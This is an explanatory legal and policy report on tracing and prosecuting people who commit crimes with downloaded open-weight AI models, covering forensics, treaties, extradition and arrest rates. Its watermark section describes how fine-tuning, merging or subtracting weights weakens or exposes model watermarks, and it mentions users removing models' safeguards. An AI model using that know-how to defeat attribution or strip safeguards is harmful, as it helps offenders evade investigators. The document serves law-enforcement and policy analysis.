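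The study also assumes that investigators already have the legal right to copy the computer's disk and memory. This is the main limit on local evidence, because police can't search a computer until they know whose it is or where it is. Of the six steps of enforcement, local records mostly help with convicting a suspect, whereas records from a company that hosts a model can also help police find one. If the computer is in a flat in a safe haven, even a complete chat history on its disk won't help prosecutors in the hospital's country.

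Even after investigators obtain the computer, prosecutors have to show who was typing. Someone else in the household might have used it, and in the Addis Ababa case the same set of logs recorded two people's work. Precise timestamps help because examiners can compare them with messages, logins and payments that clearly belong to the suspect.

### Do open weights make offenders untraceable?

When a suspect was named or located, the decisive evidence mostly came from something other than the model. Instagram reported Anderegg because of the images he allegedly sent to a boy. The man in Zhuhai exposed his home directory. The hacker in Addis Ababa left his CV on someone else's server. OpenAI found and disabled an account that it believes belonged to the Zhuhai man, but the published description of his case is based on the files he exposed.

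Crimes for profit tend to leave more traces of this kind. An extortionist has to receive money and usually spends some of it. He may rent servers, reuse a username or email address from an older account, or work with people who later inform on him. Danish police found buyers of AI-made abuse images through the seller's subscriber list. None of these leads depends on which model the offender used, or whether he used one.

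Investigators can also identify a group from the equipment it uses. In August 2026 the US Justice Department seized the internet domains behind a scanning system and a relay network that Chinese contractors had built. According to Lee, American authorities tied the contractors to a named company in Nanjing whose clients included China's security ministry and army. But the group had been active since May 2018, eight years before the seizure.

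The claim that open weights make offenders untraceable is therefore too strong, but partly true. Someone who runs a model at home, takes no payment and contacts nobody may leave no trace that police would see. Open weights also remove a useful lead in cases with few others, such as a fraud in which the victim has only an email and the number of a closed bank account. Nobody knows how often losing that lead decides a case, because investigators rarely learn which model the offender used when a crime goes unsolved.

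Lee makes a stronger case for worrying about early detection. He argues that a shift to Chinese models changes who can detect an attacker, because American companies sometimes notice and report attacks that use models on their servers. Downloaded models have the same effect whichever country they come from. The police may still catch the offender afterwards, but by then he has had more time to act and has harmed more people.

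A prosecutor has to prove who acted, what they did and usually what they intended, and can often do so without identifying the model. Anderegg's case is a partial exception, because his download of Stable Diffusion is part of the federal case against him. Krook proposes new offences for users who knowingly bypass an AI's safeguards, which would create a larger exception. To prove such an offence, prosecutors would probably have to establish which model the person used, what safeguards it had and how the person bypassed them. It isn't clear that the offence would cover someone who downloaded a model after a stranger had removed its safeguards.

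### Watermarks and fingerprints

Investigators who have only an email or a piece of malware might be able to work out which model produced it. Developers can help by adding a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in a model's output. The output may also contain a fingerprint, an unintended pattern such as the way a model tends to write code.

Most text watermarks are added while the model writes. Before each word, the software slightly raises the chances of certain words, and a detector later checks whether those words appear unusually often. Someone who downloads a model controls that software and can switch the watermark off, so researchers have tried to build the pattern into the model's weights.

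*OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) does this by changing the model's last layer, which scores each possible next word. The change favours different lists of words depending on the meaning of the preceding text, so a paraphrase should still carry some of the pattern. For each word in a text, the detector divides the probability given by the marked model by the probability given by the original model, then averages the logarithms of these ratios. A high average suggests that the marked model wrote the text.

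OpenStamp detected at least 99% of the marked model's texts while wrongly flagging 1% of others. In an investigation, that error rate could still produce many false matches. If police screened 10,000 emails, of which the marked model wrote 100, the detector would flag about 99 of those and about 99 of the others, so about half of the flagged emails would not be the model's.

Bakshi and colleagues acknowledge that their score isn't a formal statistical test. Its usual value on unmarked text varies with the text's source, so an expert witness couldn't give a court one error rate that holds for every text. Older detectors that count favoured words can give such a rate, but they missed more marked text in some of the tests. The developer also has to keep the original last layer secret, because anyone with both versions could subtract one from the other and recover the watermark. The method therefore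 can't protect models whose original weights are already public, and investigators would need the developer's help to run the detector.

Changes to the model are a bigger problem. In *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026) found that watermark detection fell from about 98% after fine-tuning (training a finished model further on new material). It fell to 15–25% on the subject of the new training and 28–40% on other subjects. At a 20% detection rate, screening the 10,000 emails would produce about 20 correct hits and the same 99 false ones. Users also often merge models by combining their weights, and Hugging Face hosts more than 40,000 merged models. The researchers' new training method raised detection after one common kind of merging by an average of 25 percentage points.

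*OpenMarkX* (2025) describes another method that also improves on earlier ones but does not solve the problem. After 1,500 steps of further training on mathematics, it still detected 17% of texts at the same 1% false-alarm rate, while the best earlier method detected 8%. These tests all used text, but the clearest crimes with downloaded models involve images.

Fingerprints don't require any developer's cooperation, so they might work on models that are already public. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) reports that one classifier could tell GPT-4.1's code from that of its close relative GPT-4o more than 97% of the time. But random guessing between two models would be right half the time, and an investigator faces far more than two candidates. *Code Fingerprints* (2026) also found consistent differences between models, but it covered only four models and four programming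 languages. A classifier that must choose among four models will pick one of them even if a fifth wrote the code.

Even a perfect watermark or fingerprint would identify only the model, which thousands or millions of people may have. It could support a case against someone whose seized computer holds the same model, or suggest that two attacks are related. It might be most useful in a case like the Taiwan attack, where investigators who found a match with a model available only as a hosted service would know which company to ask for its logs.

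## What help do treaties give?

Treaties help police mainly by giving them a legal way to get evidence from countries that are willing to provide it. In the hospital case, the state where the man rents his servers may be glad to help, but its police need a legal basis for taking a company's records and sending them abroad. The Budapest Convention has provided one since 2004. The UN Convention against Cybercrime would do the same for more countries, but it isn't in force yet. Neither gives the hospital's state much power over a safe haven.

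### The Budapest Convention

The treaty, formally the Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime* (2001), had 82 parties in June 2026, according to the Council's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026). Many are outside Europe, including the United States, Brazil, Nigeria and the Philippines.

Each party must criminalize certain acts, including breaking into a computer, intercepting private data, damaging data, seriously disrupting a system, computer fraud and dealing in child abuse images. This shared list makes dual criminality easier to satisfy, and the convention treats it as satisfied when both countries punish the conduct, even if they name the crime differently. Most of the definitions depend on what the offender did to a computer or its data, whatever tool he used, so they cover the extortionist's break-in and his locking of the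 patient records.

The parties agree less about abuse images. The listed offence covers realistic images of children who don't exist, but a state may opt out of that part and of the ban on possession. The United States accepted the part on realistic images only as far as its constitution allows, so a Danish request for help might fail if it concerned a man who had only kept such images at home.

Computer records can vanish within days, so the convention separates freezing them from handing them over. Police must be able to order a company to keep specified data for up to 90 days, and a country may allow them to renew the order. They can also freeze data at another country's request. That freeze lasts at least 60 days, to give the other country time to request the data formally, and continues until the authorities decide on that request. For offences on the shared list, a freeze doesn't require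 dual criminality.

Offenders often route their traffic through several countries. If the frozen records show that a provider in a third country carried the traffic, the authorities must quickly disclose enough to identify that provider. Investigators can then ask for a freeze there too, without waiting for the first country's full answer. To keep this process fast, each party has a contact point staffed day and night, and together these contact points form the 24/7 network.

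Handing over the data normally requires mutual legal assistance. Police in the hospital's country send a request through a central authority, usually the justice ministry, to its counterpart in the country where the server is. Officials there check the request against their own law and pass it to a prosecutor or court, which orders the company to produce the records. The records are sent back through the same channels. If the two states have no other assistance treaty, the convention's default procedure applies. It allows a state to refuse if it considers the offence political or if helping would harm its "sovereignty, security, ordre public or other essential interests".

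The commonly cited figures on delay are old. A review group appointed by President Obama estimated in 2013 that requests to the United States took about ten months on average. In 2014, the committee that oversees the convention reported that answers normally took six to 24 months and that police abandoned many requests. A freeze preserves the evidence during this time, but the offender can still attack others.

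Some countries also lack the powers the convention calls for. By the end of 2025, 54% of states had specific powers to secure electronic evidence broadly in place, according to CADE's *Council of Europe report shows near-global adoption of cybercrime laws*. Many of the others rely on general search laws, which police may struggle to apply to a rented server.

### The Second Additional Protocol

The convention's members have agreed on a faster procedure, but it isn't in force. The Council of Europe's *Second Additional Protocol to the Cybercrime Convention* opened for signature in May 2022 and takes effect about three months after five states ratify it. By autumn 2026, 52 states had signed it, including the United States, but only Japan, Serbia, Hungary and Costa Rica had ratified it.

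Under the protocol, authorities in the hospital's country could order the server company directly to disclose subscriber information, such as the customer's name, address and payment details. If the company didn't answer within 30 days, the authorities would have to go through the company's government. That government should try to serve the order within 45 days, and the company would then have 20 days to produce subscriber information or 45 days to produce traffic data, which shows where a communication came from and where it went. Even if the company ignored the first order, the authorities could have the customer's details in about three months (30 + 45 + 20 = 95 days).

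The direct orders don't cover the contents of the server, which might include the man's prompts. The police would still need mutual legal assistance to get the contents, though the protocol provides a quicker version when someone's life or safety is in imminent danger. A hospital that has lost access to its patient records might well qualify.

States can also attach checks to orders sent directly to companies. Hungary and Costa Rica both require the foreign authority to notify their prosecutors whenever it sends an order to a company in their territory, according to Overheid.nl's *Second Additional Protocol to the Convention on Cybercrime*. Costa Rica may also tell the company to consult prosecutors before it discloses anything. These checks protect customers from improper requests but may bring back some of the delay.

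### The UN convention

71 states and the European Union signed the UN Cybercrime Convention in Hanoi in October 2025. The convention takes effect 90 days after the 40th ratification. It had 96 signatories and three ratifications on 4 December 2026, according to *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026).

The three are Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam. Global Initiative, a research network on organised crime, had predicted that reaching 40 "should not take long". In *From Budapest to Hanoi*, Propp and Kennedy-Mayo (2025) thought it would probably take several years, which looks like the better forecast so far.

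| State | Budapest Convention | Second Protocol | UN convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Party | Signed, not ratified | Not signed |
| Russia | Never signed | Not signed | Signed, not ratified |
| China | Not a party | Not signed | Signed, not ratified |

Russia proposed the UN convention after declining to join the Budapest one. It had long objected that the older treaty lets police read data stored in another country with the consent of the person entitled to disclose it. A former Council of Europe official calls this a misreading, according to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against 'extremism'*. Russia's government planned to send the UN convention to parliament by the end of 2026, with reservations it hadn't yet published.

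The new UN convention works much like the Budapest Convention, with a list of common offences, rules for freezing and sharing evidence, and its own 24/7 network. Global Partners Digital's *UN Cyber Processes (AHC & UNCC)* explains that states must cooperate on offences that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. Extortion against a hospital would normally qualify. The main gain for investigators would be wider membership, since Russia, China, Iran and North Korea have signed the new convention and none of them is a party to the older one.

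Reservations may reduce that gain. According to Overheid.nl's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*, Qatar has declared that it isn't bound by the articles on child sexual abuse material, grooming and the sharing of intimate images without consent, citing Islamic law, its own legislation and its social values. Qatar may punish some of these acts under its own laws, but a state investigating AI-made abuse images couldn't rely on those articles when asking Qatar for help.

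### Objections on human rights

Critics fear that governments will use the convention against dissidents abroad. *The UN Cybercrime Treaty* (2025), from the Washington think tank FDD, argues that the convention's definition of cybercrime is broad and vague enough for Russia to demand American help with repression. CEPA's *UN threatens internet freedom privacy and due process* reported that more than 40 governments in the Freedom Online Coalition, including the United States, had warned that the proposed treaty could serve "domestic and transnational repression".

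Supporters reply that the final text is much narrower than what Russia wanted. According to Meduza, Russia wanted the treaty to cover offences such as extremism and discrediting the authorities, but it ended up covering hacking and fraud. The convention requires states to be able to intercept a particular person's traffic, but doesn't require them to record everyone's. It also lets a state refuse a request that it believes amounts to political persecution. Techdirt's *UN Cybercrime Treaty* (2024), which strongly opposes the treaty, concedes that democratic negotiators removed some of the worst offences and secured "at least a basis for guardrails".

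FDD's fear seems overstated for the United States, which hasn't joined the treaty and could refuse abusive requests if it did. The danger is greater when two authoritarian governments cooperate, because the right to refuse a request protects a dissident only if the state receiving it wants to refuse.

Poorer countries have another reason to support the convention. According to Global Initiative, many of them see it as an opportunity to get help with investigations and strengthen their police and laws. Both matter in open-weight cases, since an offender can rent a server almost anywhere, including in countries whose police have little experience with electronic evidence.

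EFF, an American digital rights group, objected to including grooming and child abuse material in the draft because it wanted a treaty confined to attacks on computers. Such a treaty would have been harder to abuse, but it would also have left out the kind of crime in which the use of downloaded models is best documented.

Governments are already discussing a supplementary protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention, and a UN meeting is due in January 2027. Anjum and Abdalla (2026), in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*, report that China wants to criminalise deliberately spreading false information with AI. China also wants possible liability for companies that provide technical support, advertising or payment services when they should have known that criminals were using their services. Russia's draft includes the criminal use of AI among many other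 offences. The EU, Britain, Norway and New Zealand have urged restraint, broadly because they think a new technology doesn't by itself justify a new treaty offence.

Anjum and Abdalla make the same point about AI, because the existing convention applies whatever technology the offender uses. The hospital case supports them, since the state already has enough offences to charge the man with, and a new one for using AI wouldn't help it get hold of him or his computer. China's proposal on support services could matter more to people who supply models, depending on how courts read "should have known".

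### Faster routes between friendly countries

Some governments have tried to avoid mutual legal assistance by letting police deal directly with foreign companies. American law normally bars US companies from giving the contents of a customer's communications to a foreign government, so foreign police used to need an American court to order disclosure. The CLOUD Act, passed in 2018, lets the US government lift that bar for countries that sign an agreement with it. The first two agreements took effect with Britain in October 2022 and Australia in January 2024.

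Under the British agreement, an order goes straight from Britain to the American company. It must concern a crime with a maximum sentence of at least three years, and it can't target Americans or people in the United States. The agreement covers companies that process or store data for the public, which probably includes hosts of AI models. British police investigating an attack on a British hospital could therefore seek a foreign attacker's prompts from an American model company without going through an American court. If the attacker had downloaded the model, police could use the agreement only to seek data from his other American accounts, such as email or a rented server.

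The European Union's e-Evidence rules, which have applied since 18 August 2026, have firmer deadlines:

- A company that receives a production order must hand over the data within ten days, or within eight hours in an emergency.
- A company that receives a preservation order must keep the data for 60 days, and the authorities can extend this by 30 days.

An emergency means an imminent threat to someone's life or safety, so an attack that stops a hospital treating patients could qualify. Orders for subscriber details can cover any crime. Orders for content and most traffic data generally require an offence with a maximum sentence of at least three years, with exceptions that include some computer crimes. Foreign companies that offer services in the EU must also follow the rules and name an office or representative there to receive orders. A company that disobeys can be fined up to 2% of its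 worldwide annual turnover.

When the European Commission proposed these rules in 2018, it compared the ten days with an average of ten months for mutual legal assistance. But the ten days is a legal deadline, while the ten months is an estimate of real delays. Companies may miss the deadline or challenge orders. Denmark is also outside the system, and the rules cover only communication services, domain-name services and services that mainly store data for users. They clearly cover a server rental company, but it is less clear whether they cover every AI chatbot.

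### Could model weights count as a criminal device?

The treaties discussed so far help police pursue someone who has committed a crime. The Budapest Convention's "misuse of devices" offence applies earlier, to people who make, sell, distribute or possess tools for computer crime. The UN convention has a close equivalent. If model weights counted as such a tool, police in many countries could cooperate against the people who supply them.

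Article 6 of the Budapest Convention applies only if a device, which can be a computer program, is "designed or adapted primarily for the purpose of committing" certain offences and the accused intends someone to use it for one of them. It therefore doesn't cover an openly malicious seller of an ordinary tool, or someone who makes a hacking program for authorised security tests.

The drafters chose the word "primarily" as a compromise after long debate. According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, they rejected a ban limited to tools made exclusively for crime, because prosecutors could hardly ever prove that a tool had no other purpose. They also rejected a ban on any tool supplied with criminal intent, whatever its design. The report says the compromise "will usually exclude dual-use devices", meaning tools with both lawful and criminal uses.

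A general model such as Llama 4 doesn't meet this test. Meta designed it for a wide range of ordinary tasks, and its ability to write malicious code doesn't make crime its primary purpose. Meta doesn't intend the crimes either. Someone who downloads the model to break into hospitals does have criminal intent, but the download still isn't misuse of a device, because the model is a general one.

A model with its safeguards removed is a harder case. Someone has adapted it, but people also want such models for lawful purposes, so the removal alone doesn't show that crime was the main aim. Prosecutors would need other evidence, such as an advertisement that promises working ransomware or messages in which the modifier discusses victims.

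The offence fits best when someone trains a model specifically to break into systems and sells it to people he knows are criminals. Even then, a defence lawyer might argue that the weights aren't a "device, including a computer program", because they are numbers that do nothing until other software runs them. A court might well reject this argument, since the weights determine what the combined system does, but the treaty's drafters weren't thinking about AI models in 2001. The argument would be weaker for a seller who supplies the weights and the software together.

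The offence also covers only tools for illegal access, interception, damaging data and disrupting systems, not tools for fraud or for making child abuse images. Someone who retrains an image model to produce abuse images and publishes it therefore doesn't commit this offence, however clear his intent, although he may be guilty of aiding another listed offence. A state may also decline to apply the offence to programs, as long as it still punishes people who sell or distribute stolen passwords and access codes. Countries can go further in their own laws, but their partners may not punish the same conduct.

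### What the hospital's police can get

Suppose the hospital's country and the server country both belong to the Budapest Convention, but the haven doesn't. The table shows what the investigators could obtain.

| Evidence | Route | Likely time | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital's network logs | Domestic law | Hours or days | They show the attacking server but not who rented it |
| Server company's customer records | Freeze, then mutual legal assistance | 6–24 months, or a 10-day deadline under e-Evidence | He may have given a false name |
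| Contents of the rented server | The same | The same | He may have wiped or encrypted the disk |
| Email account that sent the deceptive messages | CLOUD Act agreement if one applies, otherwise the same as for the server | Often months without a direct route | He may have opened it with false details |
| Records at a cryptocurrency exchange | Mutual legal assistance | 6–24 months | The exchange may not have checked his identity |
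| Developer's records | None needed | None | The developer has no record of his use |
| His own computer | Request to the haven | No reliable limit | The haven refuses or doesn't answer |

The first two days matter most. Police in the hospital's country find the server's address in the network logs and use the 24/7 network to ask the server's country to freeze the data. If that country acts before the man deletes the server, the hosting company has to keep whatever is there. Because he ran the model on the server, its disk may hold his prompts and the stolen records as well as the attack code. If he has already wiped it, the hosting company's customer records may be all that is left.

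Police face another delay if he reached the server through other rented machines. Getting records from three companies in three countries would take 30 months if each answer took ten months and police had to wait for one before sending the next request. The rule on quickly identifying the next provider lets them freeze all three sets of records much sooner, but they still need a formal request to obtain most of the contents. If e-Evidence covered all three companies and they met its deadline, the three requests would take about 30 days in total.

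Cryptocurrency records may be slower to obtain than server records even within the EU, because the e-Evidence rules don't cover financial services. The police may be able to follow a ransom payment on a public ledger without anyone's permission, but they usually need an exchange's records to connect the payment to a named person.

Open weights therefore change which country holds some of the evidence. Because the man had downloaded the model, he could choose where his prompts were kept. He put them on a server in a cooperative country, but if he had run a smaller model in his flat, no treaty would have given the hospital's police a practical way to get them.

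### When a state won't help

The simplest way for a haven to avoid treaty duties is not to join the treaty. If it does join, it can call an offence political, say that helping would harm its security, or send the request to an office that never replies. The Budapest Convention requires a state to give reasons for a refusal, but a vague reason may be enough to end the matter. Even if a government means to comply, its police may take bribes from the offender or think he is useful.

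The convention also limits a state's freedom to protect its own citizens. A state that refuses to extradite someone only because he is a citizen must pass the case to its own prosecutors if the requesting state asks, and they must treat it like any comparable case. But those prosecutors decide whether the evidence is good enough, and it is hard to tell from abroad whether they dropped a case honestly or to protect a citizen.

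Neither the Budapest Convention nor the UN convention guarantees that a state can take a dispute with another state to court. Under the Budapest Convention, a dispute goes to the International Court of Justice or a binding tribunal only if the states concerned agree. The UN convention goes further by letting one state take another to the International Court of Justice if negotiation and arbitration fail. But a state can opt out of this provision when it joins, as Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam have done.

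Even after a judgment, the haven's own officers would have to search the man's flat, because no international police force could do it for them. Other governments could refuse to help the haven with its own cases, impose sanctions or offer something in return for his arrest. These measures sometimes work, depending on how much the haven's government values the man and what it wants from the other governments. If it still refuses to arrest him, the hospital's police can keep their evidence and wait for him to travel.

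## How often can a suspect be brought to court?

Few people who commit crimes by computer reach a court, and the chance depends heavily on their location and citizenship. If the man in the hospital case leaves his haven for a holiday, police in the country he visits can arrest him, but the hospital's state still has to persuade that country to extradite him.

### How extradition works

The hospital's state can first ask Interpol, the international police organisation, for a red notice, which alerts police and border officers around the world. Each country decides whether to arrest the person named. If the man might leave before the paperwork is ready, the hospital's state can also ask for a provisional arrest and send the full request later.

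The extradition request goes through diplomatic channels, with the charges, the warrant and usually some of the evidence. Officials then check whether the extradition treaty covers the offence. Older treaties list the crimes they cover, while modern ones mostly rely on dual criminality, which requires the conduct to be a crime in both countries. American courts apply that rule generously, according to the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress. Some other countries have been stricter and found no equivalent in their own law for American charges such as conspiracy.

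Hacking and extortion should meet this test in most countries, but AI-specific crimes might not. If the hospital's state adopted Krook's proposed offence of knowingly bypassing an AI's safeguards, it would struggle to extradite anyone on that charge from a country without such a law.

A court then reviews the request. An American judge asks only whether there is probable cause to believe that the suspect committed the offence, and prosecutors may rely entirely on hearsay. The police investigating the hospital attack would therefore need enough evidence to connect the man to it, but they wouldn't yet have to prove his guilt.

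Prosecutors can't leave too many charges for later, though. Under the rule of specialty, a state may try a suspect only for the offences for which the arresting state surrendered him, unless that state agrees to more. Many treaties let the arresting state send evidence along with the suspect, so his laptop could come with him. If it held prompts from ten other attacks, prosecutors would need that state's permission to charge him with those too.

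The last step in an extradition is usually a political decision. In the United States, the Secretary of State can refuse to surrender someone even after a judge has approved the extradition. A French case shows how much this step can matter. In June 2025, French police arrested Daniil Kasatkin, a Russian basketball player, at a Paris airport after a request from the United States. American prosecutors accused him of negotiating ransoms for a gang that had attacked about 900 organisations. His lawyer denied it and said the accusations related to a second-hand computer Kasatkin had bought.

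A French court approved his extradition in October, but the prime minister didn't sign the order, according to Nasha Niva (2026). In January 2026, France sent him back to Russia in exchange for a French researcher imprisoned there, as Greig reports in *Basketball player arrested for alleged ransomware ties freed in Russia-France prisoner swap*.

### Why states refuse

Many extradition requests never reach a court. The United States has extradition treaties with more than 100 countries but none with Russia, China, Iran or North Korea, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Is Extradition?*. A few states extradite without a treaty, but rarely.

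Even with a treaty, many states won't surrender their own citizens. The Congressional Research Service calls this "probably the greatest single obstacle to extradition". Under Article 61 of *The Constitution of the Russian Federation*, a citizen "may not be deported out of Russia or extradited to another state", so Russia couldn't lawfully hand over a Russian hacker even if it signed a treaty. Foreigners living in Russia don't have this protection, although Russia can't lawfully extradite them for their political views or for acts that are legal there.

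The Russian rule is fairly ordinary. According to Hansard (1995), the official record of Parliament, a British minister told a member of the House of Lords that many EU states had similar provisions. A country with such a rule becomes a haven only if it also fails to prosecute.

States may also refuse extradition for offences they consider political. American courts generally apply this exception only to crimes committed as part of a violent upheaval such as a war or rebellion, so extortion wouldn't qualify. Other countries may read it more broadly, which could help a hacker who claims to have acted for a cause.

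Human rights can also prevent extradition. The UN Convention against Torture forbids extraditing someone who would be in danger of torture, and some states want a promise that the suspect won't face execution or life imprisonment.

### LockBit: one group, two outcomes

LockBit was a ransomware business. Its developers wrote the software and ran the website, and customers known as affiliates carried out the attacks and kept 80% of each ransom. It attacked more than 2,500 victims, including hospitals, in at least 120 countries and extorted at least $500 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Russian National with Developing and Operating LockBit Ransomware*.

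Rostislav Panev, whom prosecutors accuse of being one of the developers, is a citizen of both Russia and Israel. Israeli police arrested him in August 2024 at the request of the United States, and Israel extradited him in March 2025. In an earlier case, over a 1997 murder in Maryland, Israel's Supreme Court had blocked the extradition of a suspect who claimed Israeli citizenship, and Israel tried him itself. Israel later changed its law to allow the extradition of citizens.

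Panev's arrest gave investigators access to his computer, where they found administrator passwords for a hidden store of LockBit's source code, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Dual Russian And Israeli National Extradited To The United States*. Prosecutors also say he admitted writing code for the group, and that they traced payments of about $10,000 a month, more than $230,000 in all, to his cryptocurrency wallet.

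Prosecutors accuse Dmitry Khoroshev, who lives in Russia, of running LockBit and personally receiving at least $100 million, more than 400 times what they traced to Panev. A grand jury charged him with 26 counts, which together carry up to 185 years in prison. He was still free when Panev arrived in New Jersey.

By then, prosecutors there had charged seven people over LockBit, and three were in custody while four were at large. The three included Panev and Mikhail Vasiliev, a dual Russian and Canadian citizen whom Canada had held for extradition. Three out of seven is a weaker result than it may look, because investigators could charge only the people they had managed to identify, and the man they consider the leader was among the four at large.

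### Prosecution at home

The usual alternative to extraditing a citizen is to prosecute them at home, which can work well when the state wants it to. A recent British case shows this, although Britain does extradite its citizens. Thalha Jubair and Owen Flowers were leading members of Scattered Spider, a loose community of mostly young hackers who often got into companies by deceiving their staff. American authorities had accused Jubair of taking part in at least 120 attacks, according to CyberScoop's *Leading members of Scattered Spider sentenced in UK to 66 months*, but Britain tried him for an attack on London's transport authority.

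That attack, in late summer 2024, cost the authority £29 million. Police first arrested Flowers three days after it ended and found him hacking two American healthcare companies. His laptop held videos he had recorded of Jubair inside the transport authority's systems. Both men pleaded guilty on the day their trial was due to start, and in July 2026 the court sentenced each to five and a half years. The case took nearly two years, although the victim, the suspects and their computers were all in one country. The National Crime Agency, which led the investigation, said it would probably have won no convictions if the transport authority hadn't contacted police early.

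Russia's prosecution of REvil, another ransomware gang, went differently. In early 2022, after President Biden had urged President Putin to act against such groups, Russian police detained 14 suspects. Weeks later Russia invaded Ukraine. Only eight of the 14 reached court, and they were charged over stolen payment cards rather than ransomware, according to The Record's *Russia releases REvil members after convictions for payment card fraud* (2025). Four received sentences of up to six and a half years. In June 2025 the court sentenced the other four to five years each but released them immediately because of the time already spent in detention.

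Russia did deprive these men of their freedom for more than three years. But no court dealt with REvil's best-known crimes, such as its 2021 attack through the American software company Kaseya, which spread ransomware to thousands of businesses.

The home state chooses the charges and may have little interest in foreign victims. It may also need evidence from countries it no longer cooperates with. Evidence might be easier to get when the crime was committed with a downloaded model, because the offender's own computer could hold his prompts. The home state's police could seize that computer quickly if their government wanted them to.

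### Waiting for suspects to travel

Many suspects travel. Finnish police arrested Peter Stokes, a 19-year-old citizen of the United States and Estonia, in April 2026 as he tried to board a flight to Japan, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The United States had obtained a red notice for him as an alleged member of Scattered Spider. He had boasted on social media about his luxurious travels, according to CyberScoop's *Alleged longstanding member of Scattered Spider extradited to US*.

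Finland extradited him in late June. Extraditions involving the United States take more than a year on average, but several recent cybercrime cases have been faster. In April 2025, Spain handed over two suspects whom its police had arrested in June 2024. One was Tyler Buchanan, another alleged member of Scattered Spider (*Alleged Scattered Spider member extradited to US from Spain, Bloomberg reports*, Daily Maverick, 2025). The other was Artem Stryzhak, a Ukrainian who later admitted his part in ransomware attacks. Stryzhak's alleged partner is still at large, with a reward of $11 million (*Ukrainian National Pleads Guilty to Conspiracy to Use Ransomware*, U.S. Department of Justice).

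Even well-connected Russians have been arrested after travelling abroad. Roman Seleznev, a Russian politician's son who sold stolen card data, avoided arrest for years with the help of contacts in Russia's security service. In 2014 American agents caught him on holiday in the Maldives, which many Eastern European cybercriminals had thought was safe. Vladislav Klyushin, whose group made $93 million by trading on information stolen from companies, was arrested when he flew to Switzerland for a ski trip. American courts sentenced Seleznev to 27 years in prison and Klyushin to nine.

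Both men went home before completing their sentences, in an August 2024 exchange of 24 prisoners between Russia and Western countries (Krebs on Security, 2024). Seleznev had spent about ten years in custody, and Klyushin had been sentenced less than a year earlier. Western governments had good reasons to agree, since the people Russia released included the American journalist Evan Gershkovich. But such exchanges also give Russia a reason to detain more foreigners, and a hacker it values can hope to come home early. Kasatkin went home without standing trial.

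It is hard to judge from these cases how well waiting works, because they include only suspects who travelled and were arrested. There is no count of those who stay at home or travel without being arrested. Waiting also takes years, during which the offender can keep attacking people.

### Charges, sanctions and rewards

Governments that can't arrest a suspect can still restrict his finances and travel. In May 2024, the United States, Britain and Australia named Khoroshev as LockBit's leader and imposed asset freezes and travel bans on him, according to BusinessLIVE's *Britain, US and Australia sanction and unmask Russian leader of cybercrime gang* (2024). The United States also offered up to $10 million for information leading to his arrest.

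A travel ban has little effect on a man who already expects arrest in those countries, and an asset freeze can't block cryptocurrency that he controls himself. Sanctions may do more to reduce his income, because American companies that pay him a ransom now risk breaking the law. The reward might tempt his associates to inform on him, but he can't be arrested in Russia unless the Russian authorities cooperate.

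Naming a suspect can also damage his business. German federal police name suspects to ruin their reputations among other criminals, according to heise online's *BKA cybercrime situation*. But the tactic would do much less harm to someone who runs a downloaded model alone and has no partners or brand to lose.

Publicity also makes it harder to catch a suspect abroad, since someone who knows about the charges can avoid countries where they might be arrested. American prosecutors used to charge Russian hackers in secret, but the law firm Alston & Bird suggests in *LockBit Takedown Indicates Shifting DOJ Cyber Strategy* that they now prioritize disrupting criminal groups over arresting their members. Public charges make sense against someone like Khoroshev, who may never leave Russia, but secret charges are probably the better choice against a younger hacker who likes to travel.

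### How many cybercrimes lead to an arrest

The best-known estimate comes from *To Catch a Hacker* (Eoyang, Peters and colleagues, 2018), which calculated that American police made an arrest for about 0.3% of reported cybercrimes. It divided about 900 arrests in 2016 by the 298,728 complaints that the FBI's internet crime centre had received. Assuming that victims reported only one crime in six, it put the true rate at about 0.05%.

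The estimate is now mainly of historical interest, and it was rough even when it was made. The researchers had to guess the number of the FBI's own arrests from earlier years. The arrests were mostly for hacking, whereas the complaints also included many kinds of online fraud. One arrest can also account for thousands of crimes. Even if police had caught every member of LockBit, the arrests would have been few compared with the group's 2,500 victims.

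The result also depends heavily on how many crimes go unreported. A 2018 Gallup poll found that a quarter of American households had experienced cybercrime in the previous year, according to Third Way's *The Need for Better Metrics on Cybercrime*. That is roughly 30 million households, and 900 arrests would equal about 0.003% of that number.

Newer German figures look much better, largely because they leave out offences committed from abroad and count a case as solved once police identify a suspect, even if that person is never convicted. In 2024, police recorded 131,391 cybercrimes committed from within Germany and solved just under a third of them, according to heise online's *Crime statistics*. They recorded another 201,877 offences committed from abroad. If they had solved none of those, the overall rate would be about 13%.

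Police in the German state of Saxony solved 54.8% of cybercrimes in 2021 but only 35.7% in 2025, according to Landeskriminalamt Sachsen's *Cybercrime*. The largest yearly fall came in 2022, before capable open-weight chat models were available, so AI is not an obvious explanation for the decline.

Victims in England and Wales also report few cybercrimes, only about one in 14 computer misuse offences according to a national survey that Turner cites in *ONS*. If Germans reported cybercrimes at the same rate, German police would be solving only about 2% of all domestic cases (1/3 × 1/14 ≈ 0.024). More recent British results are harder to find because the Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2025 to 2026* lacks its usual chapter on fraud and computer misuse.

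Convictions are rarer than arrests. The US Justice Department's computer crime section has won just over 180 convictions since 2020, or about 30 a year, according to the department's *Alleged Member of Criminal Cyber Hacking Group “Scattered Spider” Arrested in Finland*. That total includes intellectual property cases but leaves out cases that other prosecutors handled alone. Americans reported more than $20 billion in cybercrime losses in the last year.

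None of these figures separates out crimes committed with AI, let alone with downloaded models. They do suggest that police identify a suspect in a fair share of reported domestic cases, but that arrests are rare relative to the number of crimes committed, and probably rarest when the offender is abroad.

### Do arrests deter others?

Criminologists have generally found that the chance of getting caught deters people more than the length of the sentence. Daniel Nagin's 2013 review, *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century*, found far more consistent evidence that the certainty of punishment deters crime than that its severity does, and almost all the evidence on certainty concerned the risk of arrest. Khoroshev already faces up to 185 years in prison, so a longer maximum would presumably make no difference to him.

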